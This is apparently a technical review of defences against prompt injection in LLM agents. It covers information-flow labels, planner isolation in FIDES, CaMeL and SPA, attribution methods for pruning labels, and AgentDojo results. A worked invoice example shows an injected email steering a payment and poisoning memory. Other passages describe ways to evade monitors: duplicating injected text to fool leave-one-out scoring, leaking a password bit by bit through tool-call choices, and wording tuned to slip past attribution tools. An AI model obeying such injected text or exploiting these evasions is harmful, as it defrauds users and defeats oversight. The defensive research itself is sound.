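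The same researchers tested 51 applications that appeared to use vulnerable frameworks and successfully attacked 17, all but one through code execution. Because the researchers selected applications this way, the one-third success rate isn't an estimate for applications in general.

The weakness is usually in the ordinary component at the end of the path. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model mostly carries an attacker's influence into a part of the application that trusts model output too much. Their examples include database queries, template renderers, XML parsers, shell commands and web pages. A team choosing which sinks to monitor can therefore start with the operations that web security already treats as dangerous, and add writes to the assistant's memory.

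Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application and tried to make its server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Susceptibility to the attacks varied substantially across seven models. Replacing the model can therefore change how easily an attacker can use a path, even if the code stays the same, which is a good reason to monitor the path at run time as well as review it before release.

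### What detection tools find and miss

Most tools that trace model output to dangerous operations do so before release. TaintP2X, the static tool that He and colleagues presented in April 2026, treats the results of 97 library functions as model output and follows them towards 236 sink functions. It also uses a model to recognise developers' own wrappers around those library functions and to discard false alarms.

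He and colleagues tested TaintP2X, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. According to *No Attack Required* (2026), AgentFuzz finds paths by static analysis and then runs the application with model-written prompts to trigger them.

The totals make the difference look larger than it is. On the 22 code-injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17, and each found some that the other missed. The rest of TaintP2X's lead came from database, file and network flaws, which LLMSmith could not analyse or did not detect. AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the 35 cases and found 7 of the remaining 12, so its low total reflects the difficulty of getting unfamiliar applications to run more than its ability to test them once they are running.

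In a scan of 4,772 repositories, TaintP2X found 263 candidate flaws, of which 95 were real. Filtering reduced these to 114, of which 78 were real. This raised precision from 36% to 68% but discarded 17 real flaws. He et al. count only four misses for the complete tool, which is hard to reconcile with those 17. The scan also cannot reveal flaws that never became candidates. The 77% detection rate on known flaws is a better guide to what the tool misses, although it comes from a small set of well-known projects.

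Some of these errors come from not running the program. He and colleagues report false alarms on paths that a check blocks at run time, where a dynamic tracker could observe the check stopping the value. They also say that their static engine handles dynamic imports and code generated at run time poorly. A dynamic tracker can follow these when they occur, if it has instrumented the code involved. Static tools are useful for paths that no run has taken, which a dynamic tracker can't analyze.

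Finding a path also doesn't establish that there is a vulnerability. Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories. It found 23,866 potentially dangerous operations and traced 9,821 of them (41%) back to a source, such as a tool's parameters. The others may have no link to a source, or one that the analysis could not follow. Separately, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had some form of protection. The sample is small and the work hasn't been peer reviewed, but it suggests that a monitor should record the checks a value passed as well as the sink it reached.

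When the program checks a labelled value, the tracker should keep the label and add the name of the check, because the check may be flawed. gpt-engineer checked that a file path began with the permitted folder, but did so before resolving the path, so the model could still supply one that led outside it. A component of ComfyUI, a visual workflow tool, blocked a list of dangerous functions in generated code but missed another way to write files. Clearing the labels after these checks would have hidden both flaws.

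### Choosing where to track

The lightest option is a set of library wrappers. The model client returns a special string type that carries labels, and wrapped versions of the JSON parser, database client and process launcher preserve or check them. In Python, the expression `"urgent" in answer` calls a method on the string, so the special type can also log the comparison. The type can't detect where the branch ends, so it is suitable for recording branch events but not for spreading control labels. It also loses labels easily. For example, Python's formatted strings return an ordinary string even when one of the pieces is labelled.

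Bytecode instrumentation works at a lower level, rewriting the compiled instructions that the interpreter executes so that each one also updates the labels. This covers formatted strings and branches without changing the application's source. But it slows down all the code it instruments, and a new interpreter version can break it. It also still needs separate rules for native functions.

Static analysis can reduce this overhead by limiting where run-time probes are needed. Before release, the team uses it to list the paths from call sites to sinks and the conditions that test model output, then instruments only those places. *Mystra* mentions a similar idea as future work, in which the tracker would activate only on code that marked data can reach. However, if the static analysis misses a path, that path gets no probes, so run-time monitoring misses it too.

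For that reason, every sink should have a probe, whether or not the analysis found a path to it. In the assistant, the amount passed to `schedule_payment` should always have the label `action`. If it arrives without it, either the program made a payment that the model did not request or the program lost the label, and someone should find out which.

Wrappers, branch events and these sink probes would probably be enough for the invoice assistant, which has two call sites and three tools. An agent that runs model-written code would need more, because that code can build new strings, import other libraries and call a sink without using any wrapped function. The team would have to instrument the interpreter, or run the code in a sandbox and monitor everything that leaves it.

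## Carrying source labels across model calls and memory

The labels in the program's code identify the model call that produced a value, but not the emails that the call took as input. To trace a payment back to an email, the tracker also needs a rule for which of the emails' labels the model's output inherits.

### Dropping labels or merging them

The two crude options at a model call are to drop every label or to merge them all into the output. For a prompt with parts p₁ to pₙ and an output o, the rules are:

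```
Dropping:  L(o) = {}
Merging:   L(o) = L(p₁) ∪ L(p₂) ∪ … ∪ L(pₙ)
```

They give these results in the example run:

| Value | Dropping | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting call's output | none | A, B, C |
| Tuesday's payment | none | user, A, B, C |
| Saved note | none | user, A, B, C |
| Wednesday's payment | none | user, A, B, C, Wednesday's emails |

With dropping, a rule against payments influenced by outsiders would never stop anything.

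With merging, label creep makes the same rule block too many payments. Suppose the company treats all outside email as untrusted and forbids payments that depend on untrusted text. The rule blocks Tuesday's payment, which is reasonable because email C did bring it forward. But it also blocks the payment on a day when the only email is a legitimate invoice. It even blocks a payment when the user types the supplier and amount, if the assistant has already read the newsletter in the same conversation. The harness sends the whole conversation with each call, so a label that enters the conversation stays until it ends.

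Merging labels captures every flow from the recorded prompt, but not influence from outside it. The program's control labels still have to record that the word "urgent" let the action call run, and the merged label doesn't include the sources of pages retrieved by a provider's own web search.

### Levels of trust and secrecy

Names such as A and C are useful in an investigation, but a harness that has to allow or block a call usually works with levels instead. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the tracker merges labels, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people on every input's list may read it. If Ana and Ben may read a salary file and Ben and Chloe may read a contract, only Ben may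 read a summary of both.

Two policies then cover most tools. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted context. A tool that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The second policy limits what data an attacker can extract through the assistant, but it doesn't stop the attacker from steering the assistant.

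### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Labels are more useful if untrusted text never reaches the planner, the model that chooses the next step. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides the text in variables:

1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field.
2. The harness compares each label with that of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
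3. The planner requests a tool call and may use the variable's name as an argument.
4. The harness inserts the stored value, which keeps its own label, and checks the call against the tool's policy.
5. If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, which brings both the text and its label into the conversation. It can also put a question to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.

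The choice of tool and each argument now have separate labels, so a policy can require the choice of a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the body.

In the invoice example, the planner would see only three variable names and could not tell which email contains an invoice. It could ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question about each email. FIDES can restrict an answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let an action depend on the answer, because a single bit is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. However, email C can still influence the action through that bit. If the planner asks whether any email calls for payment before Friday, email C changes the answer to yes and the payment goes out on Tuesday. A team that lets actions depend on restricted answers should consider what each answer decides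 as well as how short it is.

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) never shows tool results to the planner. As *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes the design, one model translates the user's trusted request into a program before any tool runs, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call against a policy for that tool. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference from FIDES is that FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents if it accepts the resulting restrictions, while CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return.

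A plan made in advance for a single invoice might look like this:

```
emails = read_inbox()                                # untrusted
info   = isolated_model("invoice? urgent?", emails)  # untrusted
if info.urgent:
    schedule_payment(info.supplier, info.amount)
else:
    hold_invoice(info.supplier)
```

Email C can't add a step to this program or call a different tool, but it can still set `info.urgent`, and whoever wrote the invoice can still choose the amount. Girrens and Wang point out that an attack through data like this needs no malicious instruction, since a false bank account in an otherwise normal invoice is enough.

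SPA, the paper's own design, catches both. It checks the whole plan before any tool runs and applies control labels to everything inside a branch. In this plan, both the condition and the amount are untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input. The planner gets no second attempt, because feedback from the checker could help it revise an unsafe plan until it passed. This blocks the attack, but it also blocks payment of an honest invoice.

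### Keeping only the influential labels

The tracker can also try to work out which inputs mattered, instead of hiding text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, consider merging all the input labels too conservative and pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe the method as looking for a subset of the inputs that produces a similar response, then regenerating the response from that subset. The new response has a narrower label because the model didn't read the other inputs when writing it, although the choice of which inputs to keep still depended on the full prompt.

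For Tuesday's payment, the tracker could drop label B but would have to keep A and C. Narrowing the label from three emails to two helps an investigator, but the payment remains untrusted, so the rule still blocks it. The method would unblock the payment that the user typed out in full, because none of the emails affected it.

The 2025 version of Siddiqui and colleagues' paper tests two ways of finding the influential inputs, one based on retrieval and one on a language model that looks up similar examples. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, their method gave a more permissive label than a baseline that used introspection to predict the label. That figure doesn't measure the miss rate or how many blocked tasks could go ahead as a result.

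Sightline, by Xu and colleagues, prunes labels using the model's attention instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats the question as open and argues that, for now, an output must be assumed to carry the labels of all its inputs. It suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information each input contributed.

### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of agent tasks for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model into text that the application will read. *AgentDojo* has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). It pairs these tasks with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 security cases. Code checks the final state of the environment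 to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, because a model acting as judge might follow the injected instructions too.

AgentDojo has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

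Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and averaged five runs. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's own code counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers read those runs and judged that none was a real injection. Among other things, they excluded blocked calls that the benchmark had counted anyway and attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. A false sentence in a summary would not count against FIDES, so the results leave out some errors that could matter to the reader.

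Fewer tasks were completed as a result. The table shows the results without an attack and the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the tools return.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, merged labels, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
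| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same checks. Across the four environments, FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for an agent with no checks.

Some of this loss came from the model. In the travel environment, many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so merging labels did little harm, and FIDES did worse because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models may reduce this part of the loss further, but they can't remove the part that comes from enforcing the policy as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

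Kolluri and colleagues cite a single figure for CaMeL and FIDES, a loss in completed tasks of up to 30% on AgentDojo. In SPA's own tests, information-flow checks reduced attack success to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 53% to 29%, mainly because the checker rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted input.

These designs also take extra time and tokens. In FIDES, each question to the isolated model adds a turn. Costa and colleagues had not optimised this, but suggest asking several questions at once and running tool calls in parallel.

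### What the guarantees assume

A result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do that because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It has to decide, for example, whether to trust a supplier's name in its own database if the supplier typed it into a web form. Reader lists are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from each email's sender and recipients, and someone may have shared the email more widely.

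The harness must also check every call that matters. If a developer adds a payment function without a policy, or a tool calls another service directly, even correct labels may prevent nothing. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. A malicious tool description can bias the planner before any labelled data arrives. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, but this mode often fails to match the capabilities the planner requests with existing tools.

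FIDES's formal secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can see the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's decisions. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to send one harmless message if a digit of a password is even and another if it is odd. Neither message contains the password, but repeated instructions of this kind could reveal it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of information flow in agents, finds that guarantees that ignore control flow are weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because an attacker can then make such leaks efficient. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee for FIDES because one that also covered control flow would forbid most public actions after an agent had read anything secret.

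Finally, the designs work best when outside text doesn't need to determine the steps. The steps for "Send the top three emails to my manager" are the same whatever the emails contain, but the steps for "Deal with today's supplier emails" depend on what the suppliers wrote. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a system can't do well on it by ignoring everything outsiders write.

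### The designers' reply on usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom built FIDES, argue that the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair because many products ask a person to approve consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own but asks before making other tool calls. A protected agent needs to ask only when a call breaks the policy. The researchers therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks.

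With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Merged labels reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates. Without approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies in advance, completed 59.1%.

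Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, and the endorsement makes the text trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then vouches for the whole email, including any sentence they overlooked.

The argument is fair for agents that would otherwise ask for approval of every action. The invoice assistant would benefit less, because nearly every payment depends on an email and would still need approval. The count also assumes that people approve legitimate calls and reject attacks. Someone who sees only "Pay Supplier A €4,200 today?" has no reason to suspect email C. The approval screen would have to show that C influenced the timing, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work.

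On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The user tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next step.

### Labels in memory

On Tuesday, the merged label correctly marks the note as untrusted. If the database stores only the text, Wednesday's run reads it back as the company's own data, and the payment passes the check. In the case of the stored revenue forecast from Cai and colleagues, FIDES lost the connection in this way when the first session ended. Their own tool, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the stored content. For the assistant, the stored record might look like this:

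```
note_17
  text:      "Pay supplier invoices on the day they arrive."
  sources:   user, A, B, C
  integrity: untrusted
  readers:   accounts team
  trace:     7c1e
```

The code that reads and writes memory should handle the label, since a model asked to copy it could omit or change it. On retrieval, that code restores the saved label and adds the labels of any branch that led to the retrieval. The list of sources is worth keeping alongside the trust level because, if C turns out to be from a fraudster, the company can search for every stored item that lists C and review or delete it. A search for "untrusted" alone would match almost everything that came from email.

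SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description of what it represents. A later planner sees only the descriptions. To use a result, it adds a retrieval step to its plan, and the program fetches the value and restores its label without showing the value to the planner. AgentDojo resets its state between tasks, so Girrens and Wang built a version in which later requests depend on earlier ones. In that version, SPA allowed 0.2% of attacks, but its checks cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks on, later plans retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of cases, so a description was usually enough to find it.

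This works for stored facts, such as an invoice number, but the assistant's note is an instruction, which has no effect unless the planner reads it. Hiding the note would prevent Wednesday's mistake, but it would also disable any useful preference the assistant had learned from an email. A company that wants such preferences could ask the user to endorse each one before saving it.

Summaries spread labels further. When the assistant condenses a month of notes into one paragraph, the merging rule marks the paragraph as untrusted if any note was, and only people who could read every note may read it. If the notes have no reader in common, nobody may read the summary. SPA applies the same merging to its quarantined model, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted and an attacker can't use summarisation to remove the label. To limit label creep, the assistant can summarise trusted and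 untrusted notes separately. If it also keeps the identifiers of the originals, the program can rebuild the summary when someone deletes a bad note.

When one agent passes work to another, the labels have to travel with the text, just as they do when text is saved to a database. Both agents must also give the labels the same meanings, because "internal" may cover different people in two companies. Wang and colleagues list lineage across several agents among the open problems. A cautious starting point is to treat the other agent as a tool and apply SPA's rule for tool results, which gives the reply all the labels of the request plus a fixed label for whatever the tool may have read. If the invoice assistant asks an outside agent to check an exchange rate, the reply is labeled untrusted even when the request contained nothing from an email.

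## Estimating which inputs a model output used

To limit label creep, a tracker has to drop some labels at each model call, so it needs to estimate whether the output used the labelled input. It can rerun the model without the input, measure how sensitive the output is to the input, examine the model's attention weights, or ask another model.

All of these methods look for inputs that affected an output, which may not be the inputs that support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding the first kind contributive attribution and finding the second corroborative attribution. A monitor needs contributive attribution. For example, if the model misreads email A and pays €42,000, A contributed to the payment but doesn't support the amount.

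### Removing or replacing an input

Leave-one-out removes one input and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. The model calculates the probability of that output given the shorter prompt and doesn't generate a new one. For an input *s*, the score is log *p*(output | full prompt) − log *p*(output | prompt without *s*).

Suppose the action call chose `schedule_payment` with probability 0.95. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, the scores might be:

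| Removed | Probability of `schedule_payment` | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.95 | |
| Email A | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Email B | 0.95 | 0 |
| Email C | 0.05 | 2.9 |

This gives the right answer when there is one copy of C. But an attacker can send the email twice. Removing either copy would then leave the probability at 0.95, and only removing both would lower it to 0.05. Each copy would score 0, so the tracker would drop C's label.

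ContextCite reduces the problem by removing random groups of inputs:

1. Remove each input with probability one half, and repeat this 32 times or more.
2. For each shortened prompt, calculate the probability *p* of the original output and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which inputs were present, using a method (LASSO) that pushes small weights to zero.
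4. Use each input's weight as its score.

With the rest of the prompt fixed, a single copy of C would get a weight of about 5.9 before any shrinkage. With two copies, each gets about 2.9, because removing one matters only in the half of cases where the other is also missing. With three, each gets about 1.5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many inputs contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on some removals that weren't used to fit it.

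In the paper's own tests, an injected instruction was the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel. *TracLLM* (2025) also works by removing parts of the input, and prunes its search so that it can handle much longer prompts.

Removing an input can also change the meaning of the remaining text. If one sentence names a supplier and the next is "they want payment today", deleting the first sentence makes "they" refer to someone else. Replacing the input with a plausible alternative avoids this, but a single alternative may happen to produce the same output.

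Another error arises when the model writes reasoning before its tool call. Suppose it writes "the supplier wants payment today" and then requests the payment. If the tracker scores only the tool call and keeps that sentence fixed, removing C may have little effect, because the sentence already contains C's request. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same failure using the example of a person's year of birth and age. The tracker also has to score the earlier sentence and connect it to the tool call.

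### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A gradient shows how much an output would change after a very small change to an input. A model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can change by small amounts even though words can't.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, imagine adding random noise to the embeddings of one passage and ask how much someone could learn about the noise from the next token. They calculate this from a matrix:

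```
M         = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
influence = trace(M)
capacity  = ½ log det(I + τM)
```

*J* describes how the passage's embeddings affect the model's last internal state, and *W* turns that state into a score for each possible token. *F*, the Fisher information, describes how much changes in those scores change the token probabilities. τ is the size of the noise. Building *M* in full would take too much computation, so GIF estimates the influence from a few random test vectors. In a job application example, an injected instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, and the real hiring criteria contribute 27.

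Štorek and colleagues prove that the capacity is an upper bound on the information that passes through, up to an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. The proof covers only small changes to the recorded prompt, so it can't rule out that a different email would have produced a different answer.

This limitation matters most when the model is confident. Suppose the sorting call gives the word "urgent" for email C a probability of 0.999. The gradient of its log-probability contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.001 here but would be 500 times larger at a probability of 0.5. With only two possible answers, the entries of *F* have size *p*(1 − *p*), which also falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. Yet C may decide the answer completely, and a sentence asking for payment on Friday could change it to "routine". GIF would correctly show that tiny changes to C have almost no effect, but it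 would be wrong for a tracker to drop C's label on that basis.

Models often make short, confident decisions in LLM-integrated programs. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to alternative tokens in one of every five outputs.

GIF does well at a different task, bringing injections to an investigator's attention. Štorek and colleagues ranked the tokens behind each tool call and counted how many of the top ones came from text that the benchmark had marked as an injection. On AgentDojo, this count separated runs with a successful attack from the others with an average AUROC of 75% to 91%, depending on how many top tokens they checked. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one, so guessing would give 50%. Deciding whether to drop a label is harder, because the tracker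 must judge every input and nothing marks where the attack is.

### Using attention weights

A transformer, the design behind most language models, updates a list of numbers at each token's position, layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every position, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1 and set how much each position contributes to the update. A simple score for an input's influence is the average weight from the output tokens back to that input.

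This average is unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it came close to ContextCite's performance with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) identify two causes in *AttnTrace*. In a long passage, only a few tokens receive much weight, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights. When several passages contribute to the same output, the weight spreads across them, so AttnTrace also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages. On one question-answering dataset, AttnTrace found injected instructions with precision and recall of 95%, against 80% for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100.

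AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns how much weight to give each attention head. It performs about as well as a linear model fitted to many input removals, even on a model where simply averaging across heads does badly.

*RTBAS* (2025) uses either attention or a language model to choose which security labels to pass on, and redacts the data whose labels it drops. A wrong decision should therefore mainly deprive the agent of useful text. If a tracker instead drops a label after the output exists, the output can lack the label of data that influenced it. On AgentDojo under attack, *RTBAS* reports that it stopped every exploit that broke the policy and lost less than 2% of task utility. Štorek and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found its attention method much weaker in their own reimplementations. Those tests measured how well the method identifies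 influential text, so they don't contradict the result for the whole system.

### Asking another model

Another model can read the prompt and the output and judge whether a given input affected the result. This needs no access to the first model's internals, and a strong judge can recognise a reworded passage. Xu and colleagues found that one judgement used about 10,400 tokens, took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.041. Using three judges for each of the action call's four placeholders would therefore cost about $0.49 per call. Qwen3-8B, a small local judge, didn't work because it answered yes for more than 98% of the pairs.

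Asking the original model to cite its sources takes less compute, but AttnTrace points out that an attacker's text can also tell the model which sources to cite.

A judge needs less text if another method first selects the evidence. Štorek and colleagues gave a judge the user's task, the proposed action and up to three passages that GIF had ranked highest. The judge's detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the whole run. With one passage, it used about a third as many tokens on two of the three benchmarks. This approach suits reviews of suspicious actions better than routine labelling, which has to cover every call.

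### How Sightline interprets attention

Sightline, the tool by Xu and colleagues, trains a classifier to recognise which patterns of attention go with real use, and then limits how often it may drop a correct label. It starts with the reading mass, the total attention that one head pays from an output position *t* to the tokens of a placeholder *S*:

```
m(t, S) = Σ a(t, i)   for every position i in S
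```

If a head puts a weight of 0.02 on each of ten tokens in email C, its reading mass for those tokens is 0.2.

The reason for using attention is structural. In an ordinary transformer, all other operations work on each position separately, so information can move from one position to another only through attention. For a single head, Xu and colleagues prove that

‖∂*o*ₜ / ∂*h*ₛ‖ ≤ *a*ₜₛ · *c*ₜₛ

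Here *h*ₛ is the head's input at position *s*, *o*ₜ is its output at position *t*, *a*ₜₛ is the attention weight between them, and *c*ₜₛ depends on the head's parameters and current values. If the weight is zero, a small change at *s* has no effect on *t* through that head. Applying this layer by layer shows that first-order influence (the effect of very small changes) can travel only along chains of attention. A chain may pass through other positions, but Sightline measures only the direct step from placeholder to output, which accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removal on Qwen3-8B.

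The bound can't prune anything on its own, because ordinary attention gives every earlier position at least a little weight. The size of the weight also doesn't prove whether an input was used. A head may attend heavily to a delimiter but write nothing from it into the result, or a second head may cancel what the first one wrote. Conversely, Xu and colleagues construct a head whose output flips when a placeholder's content changes, even though the head gives the placeholder a weight of about two billionths. They found no such case in their data.

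The tool therefore learns from examples:

1. Run the model once over the recorded prompt and output, so that each position has the same text before it as in the original call. The trace must include the placeholder boundaries.
2. For each head and placeholder, calculate the average reading mass, the highest reading mass, and the placeholder's share of the attention paid to the prompt. Take logarithms.
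3. Give these numbers to a logistic regression, which the researchers call the readout. They trained it on calls with labels that say whether each placeholder reached the output.
4. Keep the placeholder's label if its score is above a threshold.

For Qwen3-8B, this produces 3,456 numbers per placeholder. The readout can give a head a negative weight, so attention from some heads counts as evidence that the model did not use the input. Averaging the heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, lowered the accuracy score by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

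### Setting a tolerated miss rate

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that works with any score. Xu and colleagues group repositories with their forks into families, since the call sites within a family may share templates and fail together. The calibration then works as follows:

1. Take *n* families with labelled calls that the readout didn't train on.
2. From each family, choose a random call site that has a true flow, then one of its true flows, and record the score.
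3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α and calculate *k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋, rounding down.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, keep every label.

With 1,000 families and α = 1%, *k* is 10. If a new family resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001. With fewer than 99 families, *k* is 0 and the tracker can't drop any labels at a 1% miss rate.

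The guarantee holds on average over call sites and possible calibration sets. Sightline could miss everything at one call site in 100 and nothing at the other 99, and still meet the guarantee with an average miss rate of 1%. If that one site is the invoice assistant's sorting call, the company loses email C's label every day.

Confident outputs make this uneven distribution likely. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, Sightline was calibrated to miss 5% of true flows overall but missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth of the outputs, compared with 27.4% for GIF and 18.5% for leave-one-out. Xu and colleagues then calibrated each fifth separately at 1%, which kept the miss rate below 1% in every fifth but resulted in slightly less pruning. A team that monitors one-word decisions should also calibrate separately by confidence level.

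The calibration is also valid only if new calls come from the same distribution as the old ones. An attacker has an incentive to violate this condition by searching for wording that steers the model but gets a low score. Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on AttnTrace and report that the tool withstood it. Sightline's evaluation includes no such test, so its 1% is not an estimate of how often an attacker trying to evade it would succeed.

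Misses also accumulate over a chain of calls. If each call has a 1% chance of losing a label, the chance of losing it somewhere in ten calls could be close to 10%.

### Results on unseen repositories

Xu and colleagues trained the readout on 4,781 placeholder–output pairs, then tested it on 2,842 call sites from 2,103 repository families not used in training. They used four small open models: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Each model produced its own outputs.

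The main measure is Macro-F1, which averages F1 over two classes, placeholders that reached the output and those that did not. F1 combines precision and recall for one class. A method that keeps every label scores about 47. The two middle columns show AUROC instead. The ranges below cover the four models, and all values are percentages.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Value repeated twice more | Most confident fifth | Spurious flows pruned at a 1% miss rate |
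| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6 |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9 |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8 |
| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 | 14.7–29.4 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7 |
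| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 70.6–95.9 | 78.6–86.3 | 21.8–26.8 |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1 |

As predicted, leave-one-out does little better than guessing on repeated values, and GIF has the lowest scores on confident outputs. The advantage in pruning is larger than the advantage in accuracy because a few true flows with very low scores can lower a method's threshold so far that it prunes very little.

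Sightline's lead is weakest on Nemotron, where its Macro-F1 is not significantly higher than that of replacement or ContextCite. Half of Nemotron's 42 layers move information between positions without attention, so the structural argument doesn't apply to them.

The researchers implemented the seven rival methods themselves, and each method's inventors might have got better results with it. In a further test, the researchers gave each rival method the same training labels, and all seven still performed significantly worse.

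The practical gain is smaller than "43.9 to 65.6%" may suggest, because only about 130 of every 1,000 placeholders in these repositories don't reach the output. Per 1,000 placeholders, Sightline would remove between 57 and 85 incorrect labels and lose about 9 correct ones. That's hardly worth the effort for a program with one model call, but it matters more in an agent, where each remaining label spreads to later calls.

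The test data are also partly artificial. Recording real values would have required access to the keys, users and services of every application, so a model generated a value for each placeholder from the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible, but these values don't include hostile emails.

The reference labels also came from models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 read each prompt and output, compared their reasons over up to three rounds, and chose each label by majority vote. Their agreement was substantial, and stayed about the same when two of the researchers labelled a sample independently. But agreement between readers doesn't prove that an input changed the output, so the readout may have learned to predict what a careful reader would believe.

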